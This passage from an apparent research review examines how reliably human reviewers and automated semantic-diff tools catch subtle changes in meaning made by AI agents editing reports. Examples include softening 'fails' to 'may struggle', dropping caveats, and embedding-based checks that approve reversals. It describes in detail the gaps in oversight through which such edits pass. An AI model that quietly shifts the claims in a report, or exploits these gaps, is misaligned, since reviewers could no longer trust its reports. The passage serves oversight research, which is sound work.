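A reviewer could reasonably accept each change in the third column as stylistic, and few would object to replacing "can" with "may". The last entry in the fourth column shows a clear change of meaning in a diff that is just as short.

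The same point holds for any number of edits. If δᵢ is the change in certainty at step i, the total change after n steps is

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

Suppose each edit changes the stated certainty of a claim by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for any reviewer to notice. If the direction is random, the changes partly cancel, and 25 edits typically add up to a change of about 0.1 (0.02 × √25). If every edit goes the same way, they add up to 0.5.

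Comparing with the approved version can also save work, because edits that were later reversed don't appear. But the diff gets longer as legitimate changes accumulate. None of these studies tested whether reviewers catch more errors this way. The argument for it rests on the arithmetic and on the evidence that errors accumulate.

The method also depends on what counts as approval. If someone glances at each of the four edits and clicks "accept", every version becomes the new approved version, and the fourth column becomes identical to the third. Tracked changes in Word have this weakness because accepted edits lose their marking. For a sentence that reports a test result, it is safer to save a copy of the wording that someone last checked against the test and compare later versions with that.

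## How often human reviewers notice a changed meaning

Even when reviewers compare an agent's text with the approved version, they still have to notice that "fails" became "may struggle" and see that it matters. Several research groups have measured how often people notice altered text, and their results range from about 10% to nearly 100%. Much of that spread arises because some readers had read the original a moment earlier, others never saw it, and some had no reason to think that anything had changed.

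### One changed word

In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), Sturt, Sanford and colleagues tested how closely people read. Participants read a short passage, which disappeared and then came back, sometimes with one word changed. They knew this might happen and had to report any change. Someone who took in only the rough meaning of a word will probably miss a switch to a similar word, because the new word fits what they remember.

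Readers in these experiments noticed a change from "cider" to "beer" more often when the word was in *focus*, meaning that the sentence singled it out as the main point, as in "It was cider that he ordered". When "cider" became "music", focus made no difference. Bohan and Filik, in *Perspective effects during reading*, put the detection rate for changes that large at nearly 100%. The usual explanation for why readers miss the change to "beer" is that they often remember something like "a drink", which also fits beer.

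A later eye-tracking experiment in Glasgow measured the effect of focus for similar words. The 32 students caught 78% of the changes to words in focus and 66% of the changes to other words. They also reported a change in 16% to 21% of the unchanged passages, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses.

Bohan and Filik's own participants did worse. They gave 32 students a series of four-sentence stories about two characters and told them to read each story from one character's perspective. In one story, John thinks he is good at making cakes and biscuits. On the second showing, "cakes" became either "buns" or "sweets". Half of all the passages contained a change somewhere, and the font was different on the second showing so that nobody could spot a new word by its shape. The table gives the share of changes that the students caught:

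| Changed word | Similar word (cakes → buns) | More distant word (cakes → sweets) |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns the reader's own character | 49% | 80% |
| Concerns the other character | 34% | 60% |

These readers had finished the original seconds before, knew a word might be different, and had only four sentences to check. They still missed between half and two thirds of the switches to a similar word. An agent told to make a report read more smoothly will mostly make switches of that kind, since it has no reason to use an unrelated word, such as "music" in place of "conversations".

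Reviewers of a report may notice more changes than these rates suggest, though. Little depends on whether John bakes cakes or buns, so the students had no reason to remember which. A reviewer who knows that a product depends on long conversations would probably read "fails" more carefully. The table gives some support for this, because the students caught 15 to 20 percentage points more of the changes that concerned their own character.

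Reading for one purpose can make people miss changes that matter for another. In a second experiment, Bohan and Filik had students read one long story about a house viewing from the perspective of either a house-buyer or a burglar, and tested how much each student could hold in mind while reading. Among students with low scores, the "house-buyers" caught 87% of the changes that mattered to a house-buyer but only 58% of those that mattered to a burglar. The "burglars" caught 88% of the changes that mattered to a burglar but only 52% of those that mattered to a house-buyer. Students with high scores caught between 72% and 81% whatever their role. The two groups had only 11 and 13 people, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a reviewer who reads a report on behalf of the person with most to lose, as seems sensible, may miss some changes that matter to other readers.

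Readers also notice fewer changes in difficult sentences. Sanford, Sanford and colleagues (2005) found this in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, which compared easier and harder versions of sentences, for instance by varying the structure of their relative clauses ("the tester who hired the manager" is easier to process than "the tester whom the manager hired"). In a separate check on one kind of difficulty, readers still understood the harder text. A reviewer can therefore understand a dense contract clause and still miss that one of its words has changed.

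*Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse* (Sanford, Sanford and colleagues, 2006) reports that people noticed more changes to a word when it was in italics. This is mildly encouraging for diffs, which also make words stand out. But an italic word stands out because the words around it are plain, whereas the word diff of the passage about refusals has 16 marks in two sentences.

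In all these experiments, the researchers swapped one word for another and left the rest of the passage alone. They did not remove a word like "most" or move a caveat. Kaliutau's model judges missed far more planted edits when the rest of the passage had also changed, and it would be useful to know whether people do too.

### Reversed opinions

Readers can miss much larger changes when they have no reason to expect one. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that governments ought to be forbidden from monitoring e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When the participant turned the page over the back of the clipboard, hidden glue pulled off a slip of paper carrying some of the statements and exposed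 versions with the opposite meaning, in which "forbidden" had become "permitted". The participant's ratings of those statements stayed where they were, so they now expressed the opposite opinion.

The experimenter then asked the participant to read three of the statements aloud and explain the ratings. Two of the three were reversals. To avoid any misunderstanding, the experimenter also restated the position, with a question like "so you do agree that…?"

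Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, and 69% of participants left at least one of their two reversals uncorrected. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. This effect is called *choice blindness*. People corrected more reversals when they had a stronger opinion about the statement, but they still missed 31% when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. People who described their moral views as strong in general did no better than others.

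Changing "forbidden" to "permitted" is as drastic as changing "not ready for release" to "now ready for release", and the participants had given their own opinion on the original statement. But they had little reason to expect the wording on a paper form to change. Those who noticed a problem assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and practically none suspected a trick. Someone reviewing an agent's work, by contrast, knows that the text has changed. The experiment is closer to opening a familiar report without knowing that an agent edited it overnight, which can easily happen when agents save their changes without asking.

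### People who notice and stay silent

In the first experiment on choice blindness, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, then received the photograph they had rejected. They objected only 13% of the time. In these experiments, a change counts as missed if the participant does not mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice the change but don't mention it.

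Grassi and colleagues ran two computer versions, one with colour photographs and one with faces, on 64 people in total. Each participant made 30 choices between two pictures. After eight of these choices, the computer displayed the rejected picture for five seconds and asked the participant to explain the choice. Meanwhile, an eye-tracker measured the participant's pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants which pictures had been wrong and whether they had kept quiet about any.

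Participants often noticed a swap without reporting it. Their pupils also widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not they reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people mostly detect the swaps but hesitate to report them. The researchers gave participants a choice of explanations, including that they had pressed the wrong key, that the computer had malfunctioned, and that the swap was part of the experiment.

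The conclusion seems too strong for text. A wider pupil shows that something registered, but not that the person could have said what was wrong. People can also pick out swaps more easily once someone has told them there were some. And a photograph in full view for five seconds is probably easier to recognise as the wrong one than a statement with one word reversed. Hall and colleagues also questioned their participants afterwards, with increasingly strong hints, and very few more claimed to have sensed that something was wrong. Participants in the survey probably noticed some of the changes they didn't report, but probably not most of them.

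In document review, a lack of comments usually counts as approval, so even a little silence is a problem. A reviewer who sees "may struggle" might assume that a colleague asked for softer wording, or that the agent had read some newer result. If nobody asks about the change directly, the people who ran the tests never hear about the doubt.

### Experts and planted errors

Reviewers might notice more if they are experts and are clearly told to look for faults. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, tested this on its peer reviewers, the researchers who check papers before publication. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, which they sent to 607 reviewers over the course of the study. The papers were real published trials with the authors' names removed, according to *A guide to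 performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each one.

On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. They found 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

The counts could understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may stop writing. This can't be the main reason the counts are low, since reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. The error reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Many in the second group were presumably willing to see the paper published, perhaps after changes, with a flaw that undermines the whole trial.

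Between the papers, some reviewers received face-to-face training, some received a self-teaching package, and a control group received neither. The effect was small. According to ASAPbio, which promotes reform of scientific publishing, both trained groups at first found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Training did not make reviewers spend longer on a review, but it made them more likely to recommend rejection.

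Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, also found in a review of ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods. A company that tells its reviewers to be more careful after a bad edit should probably not expect much improvement.

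The 29% is not the share of changes a person would find with a diff, because the *BMJ*'s reviewers did not have the published papers. They had to work out from the text alone that a method was unsound, which takes knowledge and effort. With the original beside the altered version, somebody with no medical training could have found most of the changed passages in a few minutes, though they might not have been able to say which ones mattered.

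The result is more relevant to a reviewer who reads only the agent's finished text, as happens in Word when Track Changes is off. That reviewer can catch a changed claim only if it looks wrong. A claim like "The model refused harmful requests" does not look wrong, and is if anything easier to overlook than a badly designed trial.

### Physicians and AI-written messages

Doctors' practices increasingly use AI to draft replies to patients, which a doctor then checks and sends. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation of this arrangement by researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory. Twenty practising primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-written replies, four of which contained a serious error. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and two missed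 an emergency. In one of the emergencies, a child had signs of a dangerous complication of diabetes, which the draft attributed to a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one physician caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty message unedited.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed any given error, but at most 9 sent that message unedited. So at least four physicians edited the message and left the error in. A team that treated small corrections as proof of a careful check would have been wrong about those physicians.

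In both missed emergencies, the problem was what the draft left out, as with a dropped caveat. Only five of the physicians flagged the child's case. The physicians knew enough to recognise the condition, but the draft gave fluent, sensible advice about stomach viruses, and nothing in its wording pointed to what was missing.

After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the physicians less watchful, because people tend to check a reliable system less. The experiment did not test this explanation. Testing it would require another group with a different share of faulty drafts. If the explanation is right, it applies more strongly to agents that edit documents, because most of their edits are harmless and reviewers soon learn that.

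This estimate is rough because it comes from only twenty people in a simulation, where no patient could come to harm. The physicians' task also differed somewhat from reviewing edits. They could check the draft against the patient's question, but they had no earlier, correct reply to compare it with, so there were no changes to mark.

### Lenders and altered documents

In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), Ren, Shen and colleagues had an AI agent alter 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms belonging to one person. The agent rewrote the names, addresses and account numbers to create three fictitious loan applicants, but left the amounts, dates and layout alone. Three freelancers who had worked in lending each reviewed one applicant's files. The researchers asked them to carry out an ordinary review and note any problems, including doubts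 about authenticity, but didn't tell them that the files were forgeries.

The reviewers returned 132 judgements, one per file, and marked 115 files as clear. Ren and colleagues compared every stated concern with the original documents and found that 14 of the 132 judgements (10.6%) rested on something the agent had changed. The reviewers called three other files suspicious because of features that the genuine documents shared, such as an unusually large transfer. Several comments about cropped text or odd backgrounds described the bank's normal layout.

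All 14 supported concerns were about numbers that did not match. The agent had introduced some contradictions by accident, and Ren and colleagues had deliberately left them in. How often the reviewers noticed depended heavily on where the contradiction was:

| Contradiction | Judgements | Supported concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Within one file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

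Account numbers are not claims, and three people are far too few to show how well lenders in general do. They were paid $25 or $30 for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, so they may also have worked quickly. Even three hours would allow only four minutes for each of the 45 files.

Still, the pattern probably carries over to prose. Without the original, a reviewer has to rely on contradictions to notice a change, and the agent's version of the passage about refusals consistently describes a slightly better model. If an appendix still says that the model refused 90 of 100 harmful requests, the claim in the summary now contradicts it, but the two are far apart, and the lenders nearly always missed contradictions like that.

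### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It is tempting to average these results and say that people catch about a third of changes. The average would not describe any real situation, because the readers had different information and different instructions:

| Study | Had the original? | Knew to look? | Saw changes marked? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohan and Filik | Only in memory, from moments before | Yes, for one changed word | No | Caught 34% to 80% of changes in the short stories |
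| Hall and colleagues | Only in memory, from minutes before | No | No | Corrected 47% of reversals |
| Grassi and colleagues | Only in memory, from seconds before (pictures) | No | No | Often noticed a swap without reporting it |
| Schroter and colleagues | No | For faults in general; unclear whether they knew of planted errors | No | Found 2.58 of 9 major errors at first |
| Medical Economics (physicians) | The patient's question, but no correct reply | For anything that needed editing | No | At most 35% caught each error |
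| Ren and colleagues | No | For problems in general, not for alterations | No | Supported concern in 14 of 132 judgements |

The results also count different things. Hall and colleagues' figures of 47% and 69% come from the same people, but the first is a share of reversals and the second is a share of participants. A share of participants who missed something grows with the number of things to miss. If a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each change, and the chances are independent, the probability of missing at least one of n changes is

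1 − 0.9ⁿ

A reviewer who has a 90% chance of catching each bad edit has a 65% chance of missing at least one in ten, if the catches are independent. The same reviewer could therefore be reported as catching nine bad edits out of ten or as probably letting one through. Similarly, in the physician study, 19 of 20 people sent at least one error, which sounds worse than the rates for individual messages.

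False alarms are another difficulty. Every loan file was a forgery, so a reviewer who called all of them suspicious would have scored perfectly on a simple count. Ren and colleagues avoided this by checking the reviewers' reasons, but without genuine files they could not measure how often reviewers wrongly suspect honest applicants. Some statistics combine the hit rate with the false-alarm rate, but most of these results don't include the numbers needed to calculate them.

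The share of altered material ranged from 4 of 18 drafts to every loan file. This probably affects how alert reviewers are, at least once they have seen enough to sense how common alterations are.

### Reviewers with a diff

The fourth column of the comparison is "No" in every row. A brief search found no study that measures how often people catch subtle changes of meaning in prose when they review a diff. This gap is surprising, given how many people now review diffs like this as part of their work. Without such a study, nobody can give a well-founded catch rate for the standard way of checking an agent's edits.

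We can guess from the existing results where a diff would help. It removes the need to remember the original, the main obstacle in the text-change experiments, and it shows the reviewer that something has changed, which the people in the park did not know. When a diff marks a change separately, such as "fails" becoming "may struggle", a reviewer who reads the mark will almost certainly see that the words are different. A diff should help less with the missing "most", which has no mark of its own, and not at all with the unmarked caveat about English.

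After noticing a difference, the reviewer also has to decide that "may struggle" would mislead someone, and object to it. The evidence from physicians suggests that this can go wrong even when the whole text is on the screen and the reader has the right training, and the evidence from Grassi and colleagues' participants suggests that some people who notice a difference won't speak up. A long diff full of harmless edits could make both problems worse.

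So a reviewer with a diff would probably catch far more than the 10% in the lending study, but there is little reason to assume they would catch nearly everything. A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Two groups of reviewers would read the same edited reports, with cosmetic and meaning-changing edits mixed in realistic proportions, and only one group would have the diff. The experiment would also have to record what reviewers noticed separately from what they objected to, since a tool may help them notice changes without making them more likely to object.

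## Methods that mark the words whose meaning differs

A word diff marks every replaced word the same way, so a reviewer of the passage about refusals has to find the missing "most" among 16 marks. Several research groups have written programs that score each word by how much it contributes to a difference in meaning. Ideally, such a program would give "most" a high score and give low scores to rewording that keeps the meaning. The existing programs do this moderately well on short, simple sentences and much worse on real documents.

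### The task

*Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2023) defines the task as estimating, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each word in two texts causes a difference in meaning between them. In "Nice sweater!" and "Great news!", the words "nice" and "great" should score close to 0 because each has a counterpart in the other text, while "sweater" and "news" should score close to 1.

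Vamvas and Sennrich compared three methods that don't need human-labelled examples. All three use an *encoder*, a language model that computes an embedding for each word in a text. The embedding also depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets a different embedding in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

### Alignment

One method looks for the closest partner of each word in the other text. If h(a) is the embedding of the word a, the score is

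diff_align(aᵢ) = 1 − maxⱼ cos(h(aᵢ), h(bⱼ))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The maximum runs over all words in B. *BERTScore* (2019), a widely used measure of how close a machine translation is to a human one, uses the same matching.

In the example, 15 of the 18 words in each version also occur in the other version. They score close to 0, though not exactly 0, because their surroundings have changed a little. That leaves three words in each version. The similarities in this table are invented, and a real encoder would give somewhat different ones:

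| Word | Version | Closest word in the other version | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most | old | harmful | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| but | old | although | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| fails | old | struggle | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| although | new | but | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| may | new | fails | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| struggle | new | fails | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the program marks "most" in the old version and "may" in the new one, which is much better for a reviewer than 16 marks. The method ignores word order, so swapping the clauses adds no marks.

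For the same reason, it leaves the caveat about English unmarked. It also misses the change from "fails" to "struggle", because the two words are similar. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 would catch that change, but would also mark swaps between "but" and "although", which are harmless in many sentences.

### Deletion and masked prediction

The second method asks whether the two texts become more alike when a word is left out. It represents each text by the average of its word embeddings:

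sim(A, B) = cos(avg(A), avg(B))

diff_del(aᵢ) = (sim(A without aᵢ, B) − sim(A, B) + 1) / 2

A score of 0.5 means leaving the word out makes no difference, and a higher score means leaving it out makes the texts more similar. If leaving out "most" raised the similarity from 0.95 to 0.96, "most" would score 0.505. In a long text, each word has very little effect on the average, so the scores are all close to 0.5 and it is hard to choose a cut-off.

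The third method uses the fact that encoders learn by predicting hidden words. It hides a word and measures how badly the model predicts it from the rest of its own text, A′. It then puts the other text in front and measures again. If H is the prediction error (the cross-entropy), the score is

npmi = (H(aᵢ | A′) − H(aᵢ | BA′)) / max(H(aᵢ | A′), H(aᵢ | BA′))

diff_mask(aᵢ) = 1 − max(0, npmi)

Suppose the program hides "English" in the old version of the example. The tests could have been in any language, so the error is large, say 4. Given the new version, the model can find the answer there, and the error falls to 0.4. Then npmi is 0.9 and "English" scores 0.1. If the program hides "most" instead, the new version helps little. The error falls only from 3 to 2.7, so "most" scores 0.9.

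This idea is appealing but slow to run, because the model has to process the texts again for every hidden word. It took Vamvas and Sennrich 97 seconds per 1,000 tokens, compared with less than half a second for either of the other methods.

### The first test set

To test the methods, Vamvas and Sennrich needed texts with human labels for every word, so they adapted data from a 2016 research competition. People had divided pairs of news headlines and pairs of image captions into phrases, matched the phrases, and rated the similarity of each match on a scale up to 5. A word's label is 1 minus a fifth of that rating, so every word in a phrase rated 4 gets a label of 0.2.

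The competition's guidelines treated opposites such as "higher" and "lower" as similar, since both describe the direction of a price. One such pair had a rating of 4. Vamvas and Sennrich changed the rating of all opposites to 0, which was clearly necessary for marking differences in meaning.

They then made the test harder in stages. They added pairs of sentences that people had confirmed as paraphrases, with every word labeled 0. Next they joined sentences into documents of five, shuffled the sentences in one document of each pair, and finally machine-translated one side into another language.

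The measure is a rank correlation, which is 100 if the program puts the words in the same order as the human labels do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Alignment did best, scoring 64 on single sentences, 62 with the paraphrases added, 58 on the joined documents, 57 after shuffling and 34 across languages. Masked prediction scored 51 on single sentences and 25 across languages. Deletion scored 30 on single sentences, but only 10 once half the pairs were paraphrases.

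The alignment figures depend on one extra training step, in which the encoder learns to give a sentence nearly the same embedding on every pass, even with parts of the network randomly switched off. Without that step, alignment scored at most 57 on single sentences.

Building the documents this way probably makes the methods, especially alignment, look better than they would on real reports. The five sentences in a document are unrelated, so a word from a headline about Chinese shares has few plausible matches in a headline about talks in Syria. In a real report, nearly every paragraph mentions the same models, tests and refusals. Since the formula takes the best match anywhere in the other text, a "most" that an agent deleted on page 2 could match a "most" on page 30.

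The differences in headlines and captions also tend to be large and concrete, such as a different country or animal, and captions rarely contain hedges. Vamvas and Sennrich acknowledge that the documents lack overall coherence, but assume that the findings would roughly carry over to natural documents.

### Real documents from the Swiss government

That assumption was too optimistic. For *SwissGov-RSD*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) collected 224 documents from Swiss federal websites, each in English, German, French and Italian. The versions should have the same content, but translators make mistakes and offices update one language before another. One English page, for instance, lacks a paragraph about emergency calls that appears on the German page.

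Students of computational linguistics compared the English version with each of the others and marked every difference on a scale from 1 to 5. Some differences were slight. In one example from their guidelines, the Italian text describes a country house as mainly for receiving heads of state and government, while the English text has "guests of state". This change of scope, much like losing the word "most", has a rating of 3. In total, the students marked 10% to 17% of the words.

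The table gives the rank correlations for English paired with German, French and Italian, in that order. "Fine-tuned" models received further training on the headlines, captions and paraphrases.

| Method | Earlier test set | Swiss documents |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, same encoder as in 2023 | 45 / 45 / 45 | 19 / 10 / 23 |
| Alignment, LaBSE encoder | 41 / 42 / 45 | 21 / 8 / 26 |
| GPT-4o, with three examples in the prompt | 43 / 41 / 43 | 4 / 1 / 6 |
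| Llama 3.1 (405B), with three examples | 29 / 29 / 27 | −1 / −2 / 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 82 / 80 / 78 | 4 / 1 / 5 |
| ModernBERT encoder, fine-tuned on English and Italian | 59 / 61 / 63 | 8 / 5 / 12 |

The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's score fell from about 80 to almost zero, so the model had presumably learned patterns specific to the assembled test set and little about meaning. Simple alignment, which was not trained on the task, outperformed every language model.

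People do not agree perfectly on this task either. On 25 documents labelled by two students, their scores correlated at 56 for German, 44 for French and 65 for Italian. The German figure was 9 until Wastl and colleagues had a new annotator redo one student's work. Even so, the best program scores far below the level of agreement between two people.

The language models failed partly because they had to return a list with one number for every word, and documents averaged around 400 words. Llama returned a list of the wrong length for 7% of the texts and GPT-4o for 2%. Wastl and colleagues cut or padded these lists to fit, but if a model skips one word early on, every later number belongs to the wrong word. The models also marked too few differences, especially near the end of a document and in the second of the two texts.

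These results are weak evidence about current language models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and Wastl and colleagues tested two reasoning models, but only on the earlier test set. A newer model would avoid the counting problem if it quoted the passages that differ.

The results may also understate how well alignment works for ordinary editing, since all the comparisons are between texts in different languages. On the earlier test set, switching languages alone cut the score from 57 to 34. Alignment would probably do better when an agent polishes an English report than it did on the Swiss pages, because the report stays in English.

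### Amended legal paragraphs

A comparison within one language comes from Rykov, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Semantic Comparison of Legal Documents using LLMs*. Their benchmark, LegDiff, contains 154 pairs of paragraphs from nine Russian legal codes, before and after an amendment. Instead of scoring each word, a program has to divide both paragraphs into passages, pair them up, and give each pair one of three labels:

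- *equivalent*, if the two passages mean the same
- *contradiction*, if they give incompatible versions of the same thing, such as two different deadlines
- *addition*, if a passage adds information that the other paragraph lacks

The equivalent passages in the original amendments were identical. Rykov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrase them so that a program could not find the real changes just by looking for new wording. The result resembles the work of an agent that rewrites a whole paragraph and changes the meaning in one or two places.

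The measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of passages that a program finds with the share of its answers that are right. An answer counts as right only if the label is correct and both passages overlap at least 80% with the ones the annotators marked. The "ordinary diff" here is a standard Python program. Its replacements count as contradictions, and its insertions and deletions count as additions.

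| Method | Contradiction | Addition | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diff | 8 | 35 | 23 |
| mmBERT encoder, fine-tuned | 4 | 28 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B), fine-tuned | 10 | 51 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 70 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 73 | 53 |

GPT-5.2's three scores average 51.7, although the paper's main results give its average as 55.65.

Even the best model did poorly on contradictions, the changes a reviewer would most want to see, partly because the scoring requires a close overlap with the annotators' markings. If the annotators marked "ten working days" and the model marked "within ten working days", the two share three of four words, an overlap of 75%, and the answer counts as wrong even though a reviewer would find it just as useful. The rule affects contradictions most because they are short, averaging 72 characters against 197 for equivalent passages. When Rykov and colleagues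 lowered the required overlap to 25%, GPT-5.2's score for contradictions rose to 51, a large improvement, but the model still missed or mislabelled many of them.

Training on artificial examples did not help with contradictions either. Rykov and colleagues generated 907 pairs of paragraphs with known changes and trained Qwen2.5 on them. Its score for equivalent passages rose from 46 to 65, but its score for contradictions fell from 10.6 to 10.1.

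On the original amendments, before any paraphrasing, the ordinary diff scored 40 on contradictions and GPT-5.2 scored 44. On a small English version of the test, with 44 pairs of paragraphs, the diff was slightly ahead, at 44 against 41. When an editor changes only what needs changing, a language model adds little to a plain diff for finding the changed words. But unparaphrased amendments are easy for the diff because they contain no cosmetic edits for it to flag by mistake. Language models do better than the diff when the text around the change has been reworded too.

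### Differing phrases within a sentence

In *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection*, Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) studied an easier version of the problem. They had a language model replace one or more phrases in each of 1,000 English sentences, which averaged 11 words. People then checked the pairs and labelled each replacement as equivalent or different. For example, when "It was restored in the 1980s" becomes "It was destroyed in the eighties", a program should mark "destroyed" but not "eighties".

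Their own method copies phrases from one sentence into the other and measures how much the sentences' similarity rises. For example, "the bird flies fast over the hill" and "the car rides fast over the hill" might have a similarity of 0.6. Replacing "the car rides" with "the bird flies" makes the sentences identical, so the similarity rises by 0.4, which suggests that the replaced words differ in meaning. The method tries every phrase in every position, gives less weight to long phrases, and marks the words with the largest average gains.

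Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an overall F1 of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small encoder trained on the task scored 0.69, and the copying method reached 0.55 with its best embedding model. Two general techniques for explaining a model's output, LIME and SHAP, scored 0.46 and 0.37. A program that never marked anything would have scored 0.43, because 43% of the pairs had no difference to find.

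Lozano and colleagues also tried marking every word of one sentence that does not occur in the other, which is roughly what a word diff does. On pairs that differed in meaning, this scored 0.54, more than any method that relied on embedding similarity. On pairs that did not, it scored 0.003, because it marked every rewording as a difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.64 on the first group and 0.90 on the second. So at least on short sentences, a language model can leave most harmless rewording unmarked and still find many of the changes in meaning.

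The errors Lozano and colleagues print would worry a reviewer. In one pair of headlines, Chinese share prices "close higher" on 4 December and "close lower" on 24 January. The copying method, with a small embedding model, marked the date but missed "lower". In another pair, hurricanes destroyed a house "following" the Civil War in one sentence and "before" it in the other. The same method marked nothing, and GPT-4o marked "the Civil War" but not "before", the word that had changed.

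The test excludes phrases that occur in only one of the sentences, so it doesn't measure whether a program would detect a missing "most" or a dropped caveat.

### Negation and opposites

Many of these methods depend on embeddings, and researchers have long complained that embeddings barely change when a sentence is negated. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a fair paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar case with a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences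 gave 0.98.

Embeddings also represent certainty poorly. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used a common embedding model to compare the sentence "Global warming is real" with three others. The similarity was 0.81 for a sentence calling global warming a hoax, 0.78 for one saying there is no doubt that it is real, and 0.72 for one saying there is not enough evidence. After training on sentences with added negations and hedges, the model ranked them sensibly, with 0.85 for "no doubt", 0.58 for the lack of evidence and 0.39 for the hoax.

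Comparing how far a negation and a paraphrase move a sentence's embedding partly measures how much of the wording changed, because a negation usually changes a word or two while a paraphrase may replace nearly all of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) controlled for this by comparing reversals and restatements that shared equally many words with the original. In 29 of 36 comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding further than the restatement did.

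In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) likewise found that embedding models detected negation more easily than three other kinds of change: swapping the roles of two participants in a sentence, replacing a word with its opposite, and replacing a specific word with a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird". Accuracy was also about 15% lower for paragraphs in which one sentence had changed than for single sentences.

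Embeddings therefore do reflect negation, but a large rewording can hide the effect. This makes a single similarity score for a whole passage nearly useless as a safety check. Frias tested a deployed check of this kind, which was meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction drifted too far from the original. It missed all 56 changes that broke the meaning, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a similarity of 0.96. Its scores were worst when "must" became "should" and when a quantity changed. In those cases it generally rated the damaged text as closer to the original than a faithful rewrite. The test sets were small, and Frias worked alone.

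Scoring single words avoids some of this, because the rest of the passage can't mask the change. If an agent inserts "not", the old text may have no close match for it, so alignment can mark it. Opposites are harder to catch because words like "higher" and "lower" occur in the same kinds of sentences, so their embeddings are similar and alignment readily pairs them. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translation errors, found that BERTScore did not adequately register a word changed to its exact opposite.

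### Which changes these methods can catch

New information is the easiest kind of change to mark, because the added words have no counterpart in the original. On the legal paragraphs, GPT-5.2 scored best on additions. If an agent adds "on 400 requests" to a sentence about the tests, the change should be fairly easy to catch.

These methods can mark a deleted caveat only in the old version, because they score words that exist and the new version has no word for the missing caveat. On the Swiss website, a reader who looked only at the English page would see nothing marked where the paragraph about emergency calls should be. A deleted "most", "perhaps" or "the vendor claims that" would also go unmarked in the new version. Reviewers therefore need to see the old wording as well, since a tool that highlights words in a clean copy of the new text will miss many of the edits that make a document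 sound more certain. Such edits were the more common kind for most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested.

Swaps between similar words are probably the worst case for alignment. "Shall" and "may", "fails" and "struggles", or "after" and "because of" play similar roles in a sentence, so alignment matches them closely and gives them low scores. Yet these swaps can remove a duty, soften a result or add a causal claim, and an agent asked to improve the style will make many of them. A language model that reads both sentences is more likely to catch these swaps, but judging by the scores for contradictions, it will probably miss some too.

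These methods cannot show changes of emphasis because there is no word to mark. When Vamvas and Sennrich shuffled the sentences of a document, they left the labels unchanged, so a program that marked a moved caveat would have lost points. Even some changes of fact have this problem. Vamvas and Sennrich ask which words to highlight when "flights from New York to Florida" becomes "flights from Florida to New York", since every word appears in both phrases. A gradual change of stance is also hard to detect, because it may consist of dozens of small substitutions that each stay below the cut-off.

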